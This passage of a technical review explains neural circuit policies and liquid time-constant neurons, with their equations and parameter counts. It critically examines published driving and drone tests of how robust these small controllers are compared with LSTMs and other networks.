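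## How neural circuit policies are built

The new UN rules don't require any particular technology, so a small network helps a manufacturer only if it makes the required evidence easier to produce. The best-known small design is the neural circuit policy (NCP). *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that steers a car. A convolutional head turns each camera frame into 32 numbers, and 19 control neurons turn those into a steering command through 253 connections. Both the type of neuron and the wiring plan are unusual, and both are based on a worm's nervous system.

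### The worm's touch reflex

*C. elegans* is a tiny worm with 302 neurons and about 8,000 connections, or synapses. A tap on its dish makes the worm crawl forwards or backwards, a reflex controlled by a group of neurons called the tap-withdrawal circuit. Touch sensors at the front and rear of the body send signals through intermediate neurons to two types of command neuron. One type drives forward movement and the other backward movement, and the more active type determines which way the worm moves.

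Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) pointed out in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* that standard control problems look much like this reflex. To balance a pole on a cart, for example, a controller takes in a few measurements and pushes the cart left or right. The researchers kept the worm's wiring but changed the strengths of its connections and the properties of its neurons to suit the new task.

The model describes each neuron by a voltage, with −70 millivolts for an inactive neuron and −20 for a fully active one. Each measurement that can be positive or negative needs two sensory neurons. If the pole leans to the right by half the maximum angle, one neuron rises to −45 millivolts and its partner stays at −70. The worm's four types of sensory neuron can therefore represent only two such measurements. Lechner and colleagues chose the pole's angle and the cart's position. The circuit also learned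 to balance the pole using the angle and its rate of change, but the cart drifted slowly towards one end of its track because the controller had no measurement of the cart's position.

The circuit was trained by random search. The program changes all the parameters slightly at random, runs the circuit on the task several times, and keeps the change if the score improves. One variant counts only the worst runs, so that a few lucky runs can't make a poor circuit look good.

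A follow-up by Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?*, tested whether the worm's wiring made a difference. The worm circuit had 11 neurons and 28 synapses, 23 per cent of the 121 possible, counting self-connections. The researchers compared it with ten randomly wired circuits of the same size. Including failed training runs, the worm circuit averaged 866 points at balancing, compared with 138 for the random circuits, and also did better on two other tasks. However, random wiring may leave a sensor without a useful route to the motor neurons, so the result supports the value of an orderly path from sensors to motors as much as the value of the worm's particular wiring.

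An ordinary fully connected network with the same number of neurons did slightly better than the worm circuit on the two easier tasks, but much worse at making a simulated cheetah run. The cheetah task has 17 input measurements, and the researchers had to add a layer that compressed them into two numbers to fit them into the worm circuit. A convolutional head later compressed camera images for the same purpose, on a much larger scale.

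The worm circuit also parked a real robot in a very simple test. Researchers trained it in a simulator to follow a fixed path (forward, left, forward, right, forward, stop) by penalising its distance from a series of checkpoints, each with a deadline. They then transferred it to a wheeled robot. The circuit received a start signal and the robot's position and orientation, but no images, so it did not have to recognise anything. The researchers describe the parking as reasonable and show it on video. The test was evidence that the circuit could work outside the simulator, although it had only one route to learn.

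### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

NCPs use a cleaned-up version of the worm model's neurons. An ordinary artificial neuron computes its output from scratch at each frame. A liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron instead has a state x that changes continuously, and a differential equation gives its rate of change at every moment. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, start with a state that leaks away:

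dx/dt = −x/τ + S

Here dx/dt is the rate of change of x, S is the effect of incoming signals, and τ is the time constant, measured in seconds. Without signals, x falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in τ seconds. The signals pull the state towards a level A:

S = f·(A − x)

The strength of the pull, f, is itself the output of a small trained function. It depends on the inputs I, the current states of the neurons and the trained parameters θ, so its full form is f(x, I, t, θ), with t for time. The pull gets weaker as x approaches A. Nerve cells behave similarly, because the current through a synapse depends on the voltage of the cell that receives it. Putting the second formula into the first and collecting the terms with x gives the LTC equation:

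dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

In the leaky neuron, the number multiplying −x was 1/τ. It is now 1/τ + f, so the effective time constant is

τ_eff = 1 / (1/τ + f) = τ / (1 + τf)

Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. When f is 0 per second, the neuron's time constant is 1 second. When a strong signal raises f to 4 per second, the time constant drops to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds. The signal also moves the level where the state settles to f·A/(1/τ + f) = 0.8. The neuron covers most of the distance to 0.8 within 0.2 seconds, but when the signal stops, it takes 1 second to lose the same share of what it gained. The researchers call the time constant liquid because it changes with the input.

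In a complete circuit, f is the sum of the pulls from all incoming synapses. Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, his doctoral dissertation, spells out the pull from neuron j:

pull = w·σ(γ·(xⱼ − μ)), towards the level E

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The number w sets the maximum strength of the synapse, μ the threshold at which it switches on, γ how abruptly it does so, and E the level it pulls towards. An ordinary connection has one trainable number, its weight, whereas a synapse in this model has four.

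Because σ never exceeds 1, the total pull has a maximum W, and Hasani and colleagues prove that the effective time constant always lies between τ/(1 + τW) and τ. They also prove that the state stays within the range spanned by zero and the levels that the synapses pull towards, however large the inputs become, though this doesn't guarantee that the car steers correctly. Not all standard recurrent networks have bounded states. In the driving experiments, Hasani had to cut off the states of two comparison networks at −5 and 5 to keep them from growing without limit.

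Hasani also tested what one LTC neuron can do by giving it a simple wave as input and recording its distorted, lopsided output. He then trained continuous-time recurrent networks (CT-RNNs), whose neurons have a fixed time constant, to reproduce that output. One CT-RNN neuron had a mean squared error of 0.0102, and ten neurons reduced it to about 0.0003. He concludes that a CT-RNN needs at least ten neurons to match one LTC neuron. But an LTC neuron produced the target output, so an LTC neuron could match it perfectly. The experiment shows that LTC neurons can produce signals that are hard for CT-RNNs to reproduce, but it doesn't establish that steering a car requires such signals.

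### Wiring the four layers

The 2018 controllers copied an actual circuit from the worm. NCPs borrow only its general plan, in which signals pass from sensors through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons. A computer program fills in the connections at random, within rules that Hasani sets out in his dissertation:

1. Create the four layers. For steering, there are 32 sensory inputs and a single motor neuron, whose state becomes the command.
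2. Connect each sensory input to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons. A virtual coin toss makes each synapse excitatory, so that it pushes the receiving neuron's state up, or inhibitory, so that it pushes it down.
3. Look for interneurons that received no connection. Connect each of them to randomly chosen inputs, as many as the interneurons have on average.
4. Connect the interneurons to the command neurons in the same way.
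5. Add a fixed number of synapses between randomly chosen command neurons, so that signals can circulate among them.
6. Connect the motor neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen command neurons.

Suppose a toy circuit has six inputs and three interneurons, and each input connects to one interneuron. All six connections could by chance go to only two of the interneurons, so that the third receives no input. The six synapses average two per interneuron, so the program then connects the third interneuron to two randomly chosen inputs.

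The steering circuit has 253 synapses. Its 19 neurons are the interneurons, the command neurons and the motor neuron. The 32 inputs aren't counted as neurons because they are only numbers from the head. If each neuron received every input and the state of all 19 neurons, including its own, there would be 19 × (32 + 19) = 969 connections. The NCP has about 26 per cent of them.

The plan makes the circuit easier to draw and follow because signals can loop back only among the command neurons, but it doesn't assign a meaning to any neuron. Two engineers who run the program with the same settings will get different circuits unless they also use the same random numbers, so anyone who archives a controller for a later audit needs to archive its wiring too.

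### Where the parameters are

The control circuit in Hasani's system receives 32 numbers computed from the image, rather than the image itself. Five convolutional layers reduce each frame of 200 by 78 pixels, or 46,800 numbers, to eight maps of 10 by 25 cells, or 2,000 numbers in total. A final step reduces each map to four numbers.

Hasani reports 79,420 parameters for the head and 1,065 for the control circuit. His description of the layers is detailed enough to work out how the head's parameters are distributed:

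| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| First layer: 24 neurons, 5 × 5 windows | 1,824 |
| Second layer: 36 neurons, 5 × 5 windows | 21,636 |
| Third layer: 48 neurons, 3 × 3 windows | 15,600 |
| Fourth layer: 64 neurons, 3 × 3 windows | 27,712 |
| Fifth layer: 8 neurons, 3 × 3 windows | 4,616 |
| Reduction to 32 numbers | 8,032 |
| Convolutional head, total | 79,420 |
| Control circuit | 1,065 |

The head therefore has 98.7 per cent of the parameters, and the control circuit has the other 1.3 per cent. Nearly all of the circuit's parameters belong to its synapses. Four parameters for each of the 253 synapses and three for each of the 19 neurons add up to 1,069, which is within four of the reported number.

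Only the last stage of this system is a 19-neuron controller. That stage can be worth studying separately because it turns the features into a command. But if the head fails to pick out the edge of the road, the control circuit lacks the information it needs to steer, even if its workings are perfectly understood.

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compares the NCP system with "orders-of-magnitude larger" ones. One is a purely convolutional network based on NVIDIA's design, with 5,068,900 parameters, 63 times as many as the NCP and its head together. About 4.9 million of them are in a single fully connected layer, where each of 1,000 neurons receives 4,864 features. The NCP system avoids this layer by compressing the features first, which would work with almost any control circuit, and Hasani gave his LSTM the same head. The LSTM's control circuit has 24,897 parameters,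 23 times as many as the NCP's, but with the head included, the NCP system is only 23 per cent smaller, with 80,485 parameters to the LSTM system's 104,317.

### Training the head and the circuit together

Random search was practical for 11 neurons, but it would be far too slow for 80,000 parameters. NCPs instead learn to imitate human drivers, through the same gradual corrections as other driving networks. They are trained to predict the curvature of the path the driver took. Most recordings show fairly straight roads, so Hasani gives errors on bends more weight.

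He also draws semi-transparent dark and light lines at random positions across the training images. The test track runs through a forest, where trees cast changing shadows on the road, and the artificial lines make shadows a less reliable cue. This addresses the same kind of problem as the crash-barrier shadow described earlier, but it works only for misleading cues that the developers think of.

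The network learns from sequences of 16 frames, about half a second of driving. The training program uses backpropagation through time, which works backwards through all 16 frames to calculate how each parameter contributed to the errors. The head and the circuit learn simultaneously, but Hasani found that the NCP did best when the learning rate, which scales the size of each parameter change, was 40 times as high for the circuit as for the head. He chose such settings by informal trial and acknowledges that a systematic search might produce better results.

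As the program works backwards, earlier frames have less influence on the correction. Engineers usually treat this as a defect because the network can't learn connections between events far apart in time. Hasani considers it an advantage for keeping a car in its lane, since drivers don't need to remember what the road looked like more than a few seconds ago. An LSTM, which can learn from further back, may pick up accidental patterns in the recordings. This argument is plausible for old cues, but a short memory doesn't remove the copycat problem, because even a short memory includes the car's own motion from well under half a second ago.

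### What the equation solver costs

A computer can't follow a continuously changing state, so a program called a solver advances it in small time steps. The simplest method calculates the current rate of change and assumes it stays constant during the step. LTC equations are hard for this method because a neuron's state can change quickly when f is large. In the earlier example, with τ = 1, f = 4, A = 1 and x = 0, the initial rate is 4 per second. A step of one second would take the state to 4, far beyond its resting level of 0.8. The next step would take it to −12, and the errors would keep growing.

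Hasani and colleagues use a solver that replaces x on the right-hand side of the LTC equation with its value at the end of the step, while leaving f as it was at the beginning. Solving for the new state gives

x(t + Δ) = (x(t) + Δ·f·A) / (1 + Δ·(1/τ + f))

where Δ is the length of the step. With a step of one second, the state now moves from 0 to 4/6, or 0.67, and then closer to 0.8 without overshooting. Smaller steps are more accurate. The driving system takes six per frame, or 180 per second at 30 frames per second. After 0.2 seconds, this gives 0.502 for the example, compared with an exact value of 0.506.

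The solver takes six steps per frame and calculates the effect of each of the 253 synapses at every step, or 1,518 synapse calculations in total. The head needs about 41 million multiplications for the same frame, so with a circuit this small, the solver adds almost nothing to the computation needed for driving. It is more of a burden in training, where a sequence of 16 frames becomes a chain of 96 steps. The program has to run these steps one after another and store the result of each so that it can work backwards accurately. Another method uses much less memory by reconstructing earlier states when it needs them, but Hasani and colleagues rejected it because the reconstruction introduces errors. Training time and memory use grow with longer sequences and larger circuits.

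Hasani, Lechner and several of their colleagues later removed the solver in a design called the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC). A closed-form solution is a formula that gives the state at any time directly. If f stayed constant, the LTC equation would have an exact one:

x(t) = x* + (x₀ − x*)·e^(−(1/τ + f)·t)

Here x₀ is the starting state and x* the level where it settles. In a working network f keeps changing, so this formula is no longer exact. The CfC uses an approximation with a similar shape:

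x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + (1 − σ(−f·t))·h

In this formula, f, g and h are the outputs of three trained functions of the current input and the previous state. The S-shaped function σ mixes g and h, and when f is positive, the mixture shifts towards h as time passes. For example, if f is 4 per second and half a second has passed, σ(−2) is 0.12, so the new state is 12 per cent g and 88 per cent h. The network calculates this once per frame, without intermediate steps.

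CfC neurons are faster than LTC neurons but harder to interpret. A CfC neuron lacks the LTC neuron's separate leak, resting level and synapses with thresholds, and the proofs about LTC neurons don't automatically apply to it. At a steady frame rate, t is also the same every time, so σ works much like a gate in an LSTM. The argument that NCPs are interpretable because their neurons follow a biological equation therefore doesn't apply to the CfC version.

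### Three meanings of "small"

People who call an NCP small may mean that it has few neurons, that its wiring is sparse, or that each neuron does more work, so fewer are needed. These properties are independent, since a network can have thousands of sparsely wired neurons or a handful of simple neurons that all connect to one another. In *new deep learning models*, IST Austria's announcement of the 2020 work, the researchers credit the neuron model and the architecture together, but an engineer who wants to use only one of them needs to know what each contributes.

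There are simpler ways to get a compact controller. An engineer can build a standard, fully connected recurrent network with only 19 neurons, or prune a larger network by removing most of its connections. Hasani trained LSTMs and CT-RNNs of both kinds for comparison. In the pruned versions, he forced 95 per cent of the weights to be zero during training.

The table compares only the control circuits. The figures for the NCP and the dense 64-neuron networks come from Hasani, and the others follow from each network's structure.

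| Control circuit | Neurons | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 253 | 1,065 |
| Dense CT-RNN | 19 | 969 | about 1,000 |
| Dense LSTM | 19 | about 3,900 | about 4,000 |
| LSTM, 95% pruned | 64 | about 1,200 | about 1,500 |
| Dense CT-RNN | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 |
| Dense LSTM | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 |

A dense CT-RNN with 19 neurons has about as many parameters as the NCP. It has 969 connections to the NCP's 253, but each needs only one parameter instead of four. Signals are easier to trace through the NCP because it has fewer connections. The effect of a single connection is harder to work out by hand, however, because it depends on a threshold, a steepness, a maximum strength and the state of the receiving neuron.

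A 19-neuron NCP and a 64-neuron LSTM differ in number of neurons, wiring and neuron model, so comparing them can't show which of these explains a difference in their driving. The smaller and pruned networks help to separate these factors, as do two NCP variants that Hasani built, one with random wiring and one fully connected. On recorded driving, the dense 19-neuron LSTM was nearly as accurate as the standard NCP, while both variants had larger average errors. LTC neurons alone therefore don't seem to explain the NCP's results.

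## What driving tests of small controllers found

The researchers who designed the 19-neuron NCP had it steer a real car as well as testing it on recorded driving, because low errors on recordings don't show that a controller can keep a car on the road. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, they claim "superior generalizability, interpretability and robustness" compared with much larger networks. Hasani's dissertation describes the experiments more fully, including several details that limit what they can show.

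### Nineteen neurons on a private road

The car was a Toyota Prius with a forward-facing camera and computer-operated steering. The researchers recorded about 94 minutes of driving on a private road system. They trained the networks on three quarters of the recordings and used the rest to decide when to stop training. Then they tested the networks on the same roads. Hasani concludes that NCPs can control a vehicle in "previously unseen environments", but testing on the training roads is weak evidence for that.

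For each lap, a person brought the car to a constant 4.47 metres per second (10 mph), then let the network steer it once around the outermost road. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and the researchers counted the intervention as a crash, so one lap could include several crashes.

The tests compared the NCP, an LSTM with 64 neurons, a CT-RNN with 64 neurons, and a convolutional network based on NVIDIA's design. The convolutional network had no memory and computed each command from a single frame. The other three had convolutional heads of the same design, but each head learned its own weights together with its control circuit.

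Every network drove five laps with clean images. The researchers then scaled the pixel values to between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and added random noise with a variance of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. These variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.32, 0.45 and 0.55, so the strongest noise typically shifted a pixel by more than half the range from black to white. This is much worse than the grain in an ordinary night-time image. Hasani mentions artificial shadows in the training images, but not this kind of noise.

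He reports that the NCP stayed on the road significantly better than the other networks as the noise increased. Under the strongest noise, the LSTM and the convolutional network drove off the road at two places where the NCP and the CT-RNN kept going.

The evidence is thin, however. Hasani gives the crash counts only as bars in a chart whose scale runs to 25. He writes in the text that each network drove two laps at each noise level, but in the chart's caption he gives three. He also lists only one training run for each network that drove the car. Training starts from random weights, so a second LSTM might have driven noticeably better or worse. Outsiders can at least check the counts, because the researchers released the data from the test drives and a video for each of the 16 combinations of network and noise level.

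### Why the LSTM predicted well and drove badly

Nobody could have predicted these results from the open-loop errors:

| Network | Boston, training error | Boston, test error | Test track, validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.41 | 4.28 ± 4.63 | 6.44 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 0.23 | 3.43 ± 4.55 | 4.62 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 0.19 | 3.17 ± 3.85 | 3.70 |
| NCP, 19 neurons | 0.43 | 3.22 ± 3.92 | 5.09 |

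The Boston figures come from a separate set of recordings, made on motorways, local roads and residential streets in dry, wet and snowy weather. Hasani removed lane changes, crossings and congestion, then split the rest into ten parts. For each part, he trained a network on the other nine and tested it on that one. He gives the length of this set as 94 minutes in one place and about five hours in another. The 94 minutes may be a mistake, since the test-track recordings are also that long. The last column shows the errors on the quarter of the test-track recordings that the networks didn't train on.

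The LSTM had the lowest test error both in Boston and on the test track. In Boston, its error was only 0.05 lower than the NCP's, a small difference given that the error varied by almost 4 between parts of the recordings. On the test track, its error was 27 per cent lower than the NCP's, but it left the road more often than the NCP once the researchers added noise.

The usual gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests partly explains this. The LSTM copied the driver well on clean images from a well-driven car, but the noisy laps took it outside those conditions. All four networks faced this problem, however, so it doesn't explain why the LSTM did worse than the NCP.

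Hasani blames the LSTM's reliance on past observations. When the earlier frames are misleading, its memory can prolong the error.

NCPs also have a memory, but their neurons may smooth out some of the noise. Suppose that an LTC neuron has a time constant of 0.2 seconds and that noise makes its input vary randomly from frame to frame. At 30 frames per second, the neuron keeps e^(−1/6), or 85 per cent, of its old state at each frame. Averaging over many frames in this way reduces the jitter to about 29 per cent of its original size. The neuron also responds about 0.2 seconds late, but at 4.47 metres per second the car covers only 0.9 metres in that time. At 30 metres per second, it would cover 6 metres, so smoothing that helps on a slow test lap could be harmful on a motorway.

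Hasani's measurements are consistent with this explanation. He recorded each neuron's largest change between consecutive frames, and these changes were markedly smaller in the NCP. However, an LSTM's gates can also retain old values and average out noise if it is trained to do so. Training the LSTM on noisy images would show whether the problem was its design or only its lack of training on such images.

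### What the saliency maps highlighted

Hasani used VisualBackProp to make saliency maps during the drives. The NCP's maps highlighted the road near the horizon. The LSTM's mostly highlighted the roadsides and changed with the lighting, and the CT-RNN's were inconsistent. The convolutional network's maps highlighted the roadsides but not the road. Hasani considers the horizon the right thing to steer by and concludes that only the NCP had learned the desirable causal structure of lane-keeping. But roadsides also show where a road is going, and VisualBackProp only shows what the head responded to, so the maps can't establish what caused the steering.

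To measure how much noise disturbed the maps, Hasani made two maps of each frame, one from the clean image and one from the noisy image. He compared them using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure from image processing. With his settings it is

SSIM = [(2m₁m₂ + c₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)] · [(2s₁₂ + c₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two maps, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and s₁₂ is their covariance, which is large when the same places are bright in both. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fractions stable when the maps are almost black. Identical maps score 1. If two maps have the same average brightness and a standard deviation of 40, but their covariance is only 800 instead of 1,600, the first bracket is 1 and the second is about 0.51, so the SSIM is 0.51.

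Over 200 frames, the NCP's maps changed least at each noise level. But a stable map isn't necessarily correct, because a head that highlighted the same patch of tarmac whatever the camera recorded would score close to 1.

Differences in training might also have contributed to the result. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.000025 for the NCP's head and 0.0005, twenty times as high, for the other networks. They also trained the NCP for 55 passes through the data, compared with 12 for the LSTM. The saliency maps come entirely from the head, so a head that learned more slowly and for longer could have produced steadier maps regardless of the circuit that followed it.

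### Separating the wiring from the neurons

The NCP differed from its competitors in size, wiring and type of neuron, so we can't tell from the 2020 drives which of these helped. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tried to separate their effects in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?* Their team included several of the original researchers, including Hasani.

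The researchers compared two models of how one neuron affects another. An electrical synapse has a fixed strength and transmits a signal proportional to the difference between the two neurons' states, which leads to a CT-RNN. A chemical synapse has a threshold and opens gradually, as in an LTC neuron. The researchers tested both types in NCP wiring and in fully connected circuits.

The tests used VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from real recordings, here made in summer and winter. The training data included views from a car pointing in the wrong direction, so that the networks could learn to recover. Each network then drove 125 times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of drives in which the car left the road. The parameter counts cover only the control circuits.

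| Control circuit | Parameters | No noise, summer / winter | Variance 0.1, summer / winter | Variance 0.2, summer / winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 1,833 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1 |
| LTC, fully connected, 19 neurons | 6,365 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 18 / 2 |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 19 neurons | 482 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 8 |
| CT-RNN, NCP wiring, 64 neurons | 1,828 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 |
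| CT-RNN, fully connected, 64 neurons | 8,320 | 0 / 2 | 9 / 6 | 68 / 25 |

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a controller with a 2.4 per cent chance of leaving the road on each drive would still complete 125 drives without a crash about one time in twenty.

Wiring greatly affected how often the CT-RNNs crashed. With 64 neurons and the stronger noise, the sparse version crashed in 5 per cent of summer drives and the fully connected version in 68 per cent. The corresponding rates for the LTC circuits were 11 and 18 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

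The benefit of chemical synapses depends on whether the networks being compared have similar numbers of neurons or of parameters. Among sparse circuits with 19 neurons, the LTC version crashed about half as often as the CT-RNN in summer. But its chemical synapses have more parameters, and when Farsang and colleagues gave the CT-RNN 64 neurons to compensate, it crashed less than the LTC circuit in summer and slightly more in winter. Their conclusion that chemical synapses make driving more robust is therefore too general.

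These results also complicate two explanations for the NCP's success in 2020, smooth steering and stable saliency maps. Measured by the largest change in steering command between consecutive frames, the fully connected CT-RNN steered about as smoothly as either LTC circuit on clean summer images, but it crashed most often under noise. The LTC circuit with NCP wiring had the most stable saliency maps, but the 64-neuron CT-RNN with the same wiring plan crashed less in the noisiest summer test. Smooth steering and stable maps may help, but neither is a good substitute for counting crashes.

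### A neuron with two variable speeds

Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, went a step further with the neuron model. Radu Grosu, whose group at TU Wien did this work, was also one of the authors of the 2020 paper. In an LTC neuron, the input changes how quickly the state leaks away. In a liquid-resistance liquid-capacitance (LRC) neuron, a further factor ε, which also depends on the input, speeds up or slows down every change:

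dh/dt = ε · [−σ(f)·h + tanh(u)·e], with ε = σ(w + k) − σ(w − k)

Here h is the neuron's state, f and u are sums over its incoming synapses, e is a trained level, w is a weighted sum of the inputs and neuron states, and k is a trained constant. The function σ runs from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. If k is 2 and w is 0, ε is 0.76. If w rises to 4, ε falls to 0.12 and the neuron reacts about six times more slowly. It still settles at the same level because ε multiplies both terms in the brackets.

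All the networks in this comparison had 19 fully connected neurons, so differences between them can't come from the number of neurons or from sparse wiring. On recordings, the two LRC versions had validation errors of 0.139 and 0.142, compared with 0.145 for an LSTM and 0.181 for an LTC network. With extra weight on sharp bends, the LTC network had a slightly lower error (0.010) than the other three (0.011). Each network had only three training runs, so the LSTM and the LRC versions are practically tied.

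The saliency maps differed more. Farsang and Grosu compared 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy maps for each season, and the LRC networks' maps were the most stable. They also let the networks drive in VISTA to study individual neurons, but they give no crash rates. Map stability matched the crashes poorly in 2024, so it is hard to say whether an LRC network would drive better in noise.

### The LSTM that kept driving

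*Depth Matters* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2025), another study from Grosu's group, had a very different outcome. It used a one-tenth-scale car with a camera that also measures distance. An experienced driver steered the car around five indoor tracks, in both directions and at up to 0.9 metres per second, which produced about 100,000 labelled frames.

The researchers combined four control circuits with five convolutional heads. The LTC and CfC circuits had 19 neurons in NCP wiring, while the LSTM and LRC circuits had 64. One head used only the colour image. Another, early fusion, added depth to each pixel's three colour values as a fourth. A third, late fusion, processed colour and depth separately and joined the results at the end. The remaining two used depth to adjust which points in the image the last layer combined.

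On recordings, the LSTM had the lowest error with four of the five heads, and the LTC circuit had the highest with four. Clement and colleagues then tested whether the most promising combinations could drive the car for five laps without a crash. Only two LSTMs, one CfC and one LRC circuit did, each using depth in a different way. Neither of the LTC circuits they tried finished, nor did any controller that used only colour images.

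The CfC's success is a point in favour of small circuits. With the late-fusion head, its error on recordings was about 50 per cent higher than the LSTM's, yet it completed the laps while the LSTM crashed. But when the researchers added noise with a variance of 0.1, the CfC, the LRC circuit and one of the LSTMs crashed. Only the LSTM with early fusion kept driving, and it also did so at variances of 0.2 and 0.3. At these three noise levels, its saliency maps scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.67 for similarity to the maps produced without noise.

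In 2020, the LSTM was one of the networks that drove off the road in noise. The new result shows that an LSTM can drive through heavy noise, and that the head matters a great deal. Both LSTMs that finished the clean laps had 64 neurons, but one stayed on the track in noise and the other crashed, and the main difference between them was how their heads used depth. The result doesn't prove that LSTMs are more robust than NCPs, because the two weren't tested in noise with the same head.

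### Nearly equal scores from another group

The studies described so far all involved people from the original research programme, who had a stake in the designs. In *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning*, Razzaq and Zhao (2026), of the University of Science and Technology of China, tested NCPs as competitors to their own design. That design uses similar sparse wiring inside a transformer-style attention mechanism.

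The tests used two steering tasks. In the first, based on a simple racing game, a network chooses from a fixed set of steering actions, and its score is the percentage it gets right. In the second, the network predicts continuous steering values from a driving simulator, and its score is the prediction error, so lower is better.

| Network | Racing game, % correct | Simulator, squared error |
|---|---|---|
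| LTC with NCP wiring | 79.19 ± 1.55 | 0.0228 ± 0.0022 |
| LTC, fully connected | 76.37 ± 3.01 | 0.0245 ± 0.0024 |
| CfC with NCP wiring | 80.73 ± 0.22 | 0.0212 ± 0.0014 |
| CT-RNN | 80.21 ± 0.27 | 0.0206 ± 0.0013 |
| Standard attention | 79.99 ± 0.49 | 0.0185 ± 0.0017 |
| NAC | 80.59 ± 1.82 | 0.0173 ± 0.0006 |

Almost every network scored about 80 per cent in the racing game. In the simulator, the LTC circuit with NCP wiring had a 23 per cent higher error than standard attention. Razzaq and Zhao had a reason to want their own design to win and may have tuned it more carefully than its competitors, but that wouldn't explain why the NCPs also had no clear advantage over the other competitors.

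They also replaced the NCP wiring inside their own design with random wiring. The simulator error rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0178, an increase smaller than the variation between training runs. In Hasani's Boston test, random wiring raised the NCP's error from 3.22 to 5.19. The two designs use the wiring differently, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other, but they show that the worm-inspired wiring doesn't benefit every network.

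These scores measure how well the networks predict steering. The NCP had no real advantage at prediction in the 2020 study either, and its claimed strength appeared only when it had to drive in noise. Razzaq and Zhao's null result is therefore useful evidence about accuracy, but it doesn't settle the claim about robustness.

### Drones in unfamiliar places

The best evidence for the programme's claims about unfamiliar surroundings comes from drone flights. *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained at MIT to fly a small drone towards an object using only its camera. A human pilot recorded the training flights in a wood. The researchers then tested the networks there, in a neighbouring part of the wood, on a campus lawn surrounded by buildings, and on a brick patio.

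Each test flight began about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight counted as a success if the drone got within 2 metres and kept the chair in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. On the patio, the researchers added other chairs, some of them also red. Each network made 40 flights in each place. The table gives the number of successes:

| Network | Training wood | Nearby wood | Lawn | Patio |
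|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP-style circuit with CfC neurons | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP with LTC neurons | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN are recurrent networks that, like LTC circuits, use differential equations. The temporal convolutional network, which processes its input in sliding windows over time, failed almost everywhere, even in the wood used for training, so beating it means little. The comparison with the LSTM is the most informative.

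In the training wood, the LSTM and the CfC circuit did about equally well, with 33 and 34 successful flights out of 40. On the patio, the CfC circuit succeeded 27 times and the LSTM 11 times. Something about the CfC circuit, or about what it had learned, therefore transferred better to a new place, and its lead on the patio wasn't simply due to being better at the task in general.

The LTC version's results are less consistent. It succeeded in every trial in the training wood and clearly beat the LSTM on the patio, but on the lawn it succeeded 23 times and the LSTM 25. Chahine and colleagues write that both of their designs outperformed the other models, which fits the overall pattern but not the lawn results.

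They also tested the networks from further away in the training wood, with ten flights at each distance. The CfC circuit reached the chair in nine flights from 20 metres and two from 30 metres. The LSTM lost sight of it every time at both distances. When the researchers changed the brightness, contrast, colour and noise of recorded images in an offline test, the CfC circuit's predicted flight path moved least.

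Chahine and colleagues conclude that only liquid networks are this robust, but they tested only six networks, so their experiments can't rule out others. Flying towards one conspicuous object is also much simpler than driving in traffic. The result is still stronger evidence about distribution shift than the 2020 laps, because the drones flew in places that the training data didn't cover, and each network made many more attempts.

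### Does being small make a controller robust?

A network with few parameters has less room to memorise incidental details in its training data, such as the shadow of a crash barrier, so it may have to rely on features that are useful more often, such as the direction of the road.

But this argument doesn't apply well to the driving systems, because nearly all the parameters in Hasani's system are in the convolutional head, which could easily learn to respond to a shadow. The LSTM and the CT-RNN had heads of the same size. Hasani also trained LSTMs and CT-RNNs with only 19 neurons, but he tested them only on recordings and didn't let them steer the car. If a 19-neuron LSTM had also crashed less than the large one, that would have supported the idea that small networks crash less because they are small.

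The sparse CT-RNNs from 2024 come closest to a proper test of the effect of size, because they share a wiring plan and a type of neuron and differ mainly in size. Going from 19 to 64 neurons reduced crashes under the stronger noise from 20 to 5 per cent in summer and from 8 to 3 per cent in winter. But the fully connected CT-RNN had the most parameters and did worst, so more parameters don't reliably help. The evidence suggests that sparse wiring and the choice of head matter more than the number of neurons.

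A theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, the universal law of robustness, even seems to imply that small networks should be fragile. Chahine and colleagues summarise it as saying that worst-case robustness requires at least about n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the quantity of numbers in each. In its more general form, and leaving out constants and minor factors, it is

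L ≥ √(n·d / p)

where p is the number of parameters and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A robust network needs a small L.

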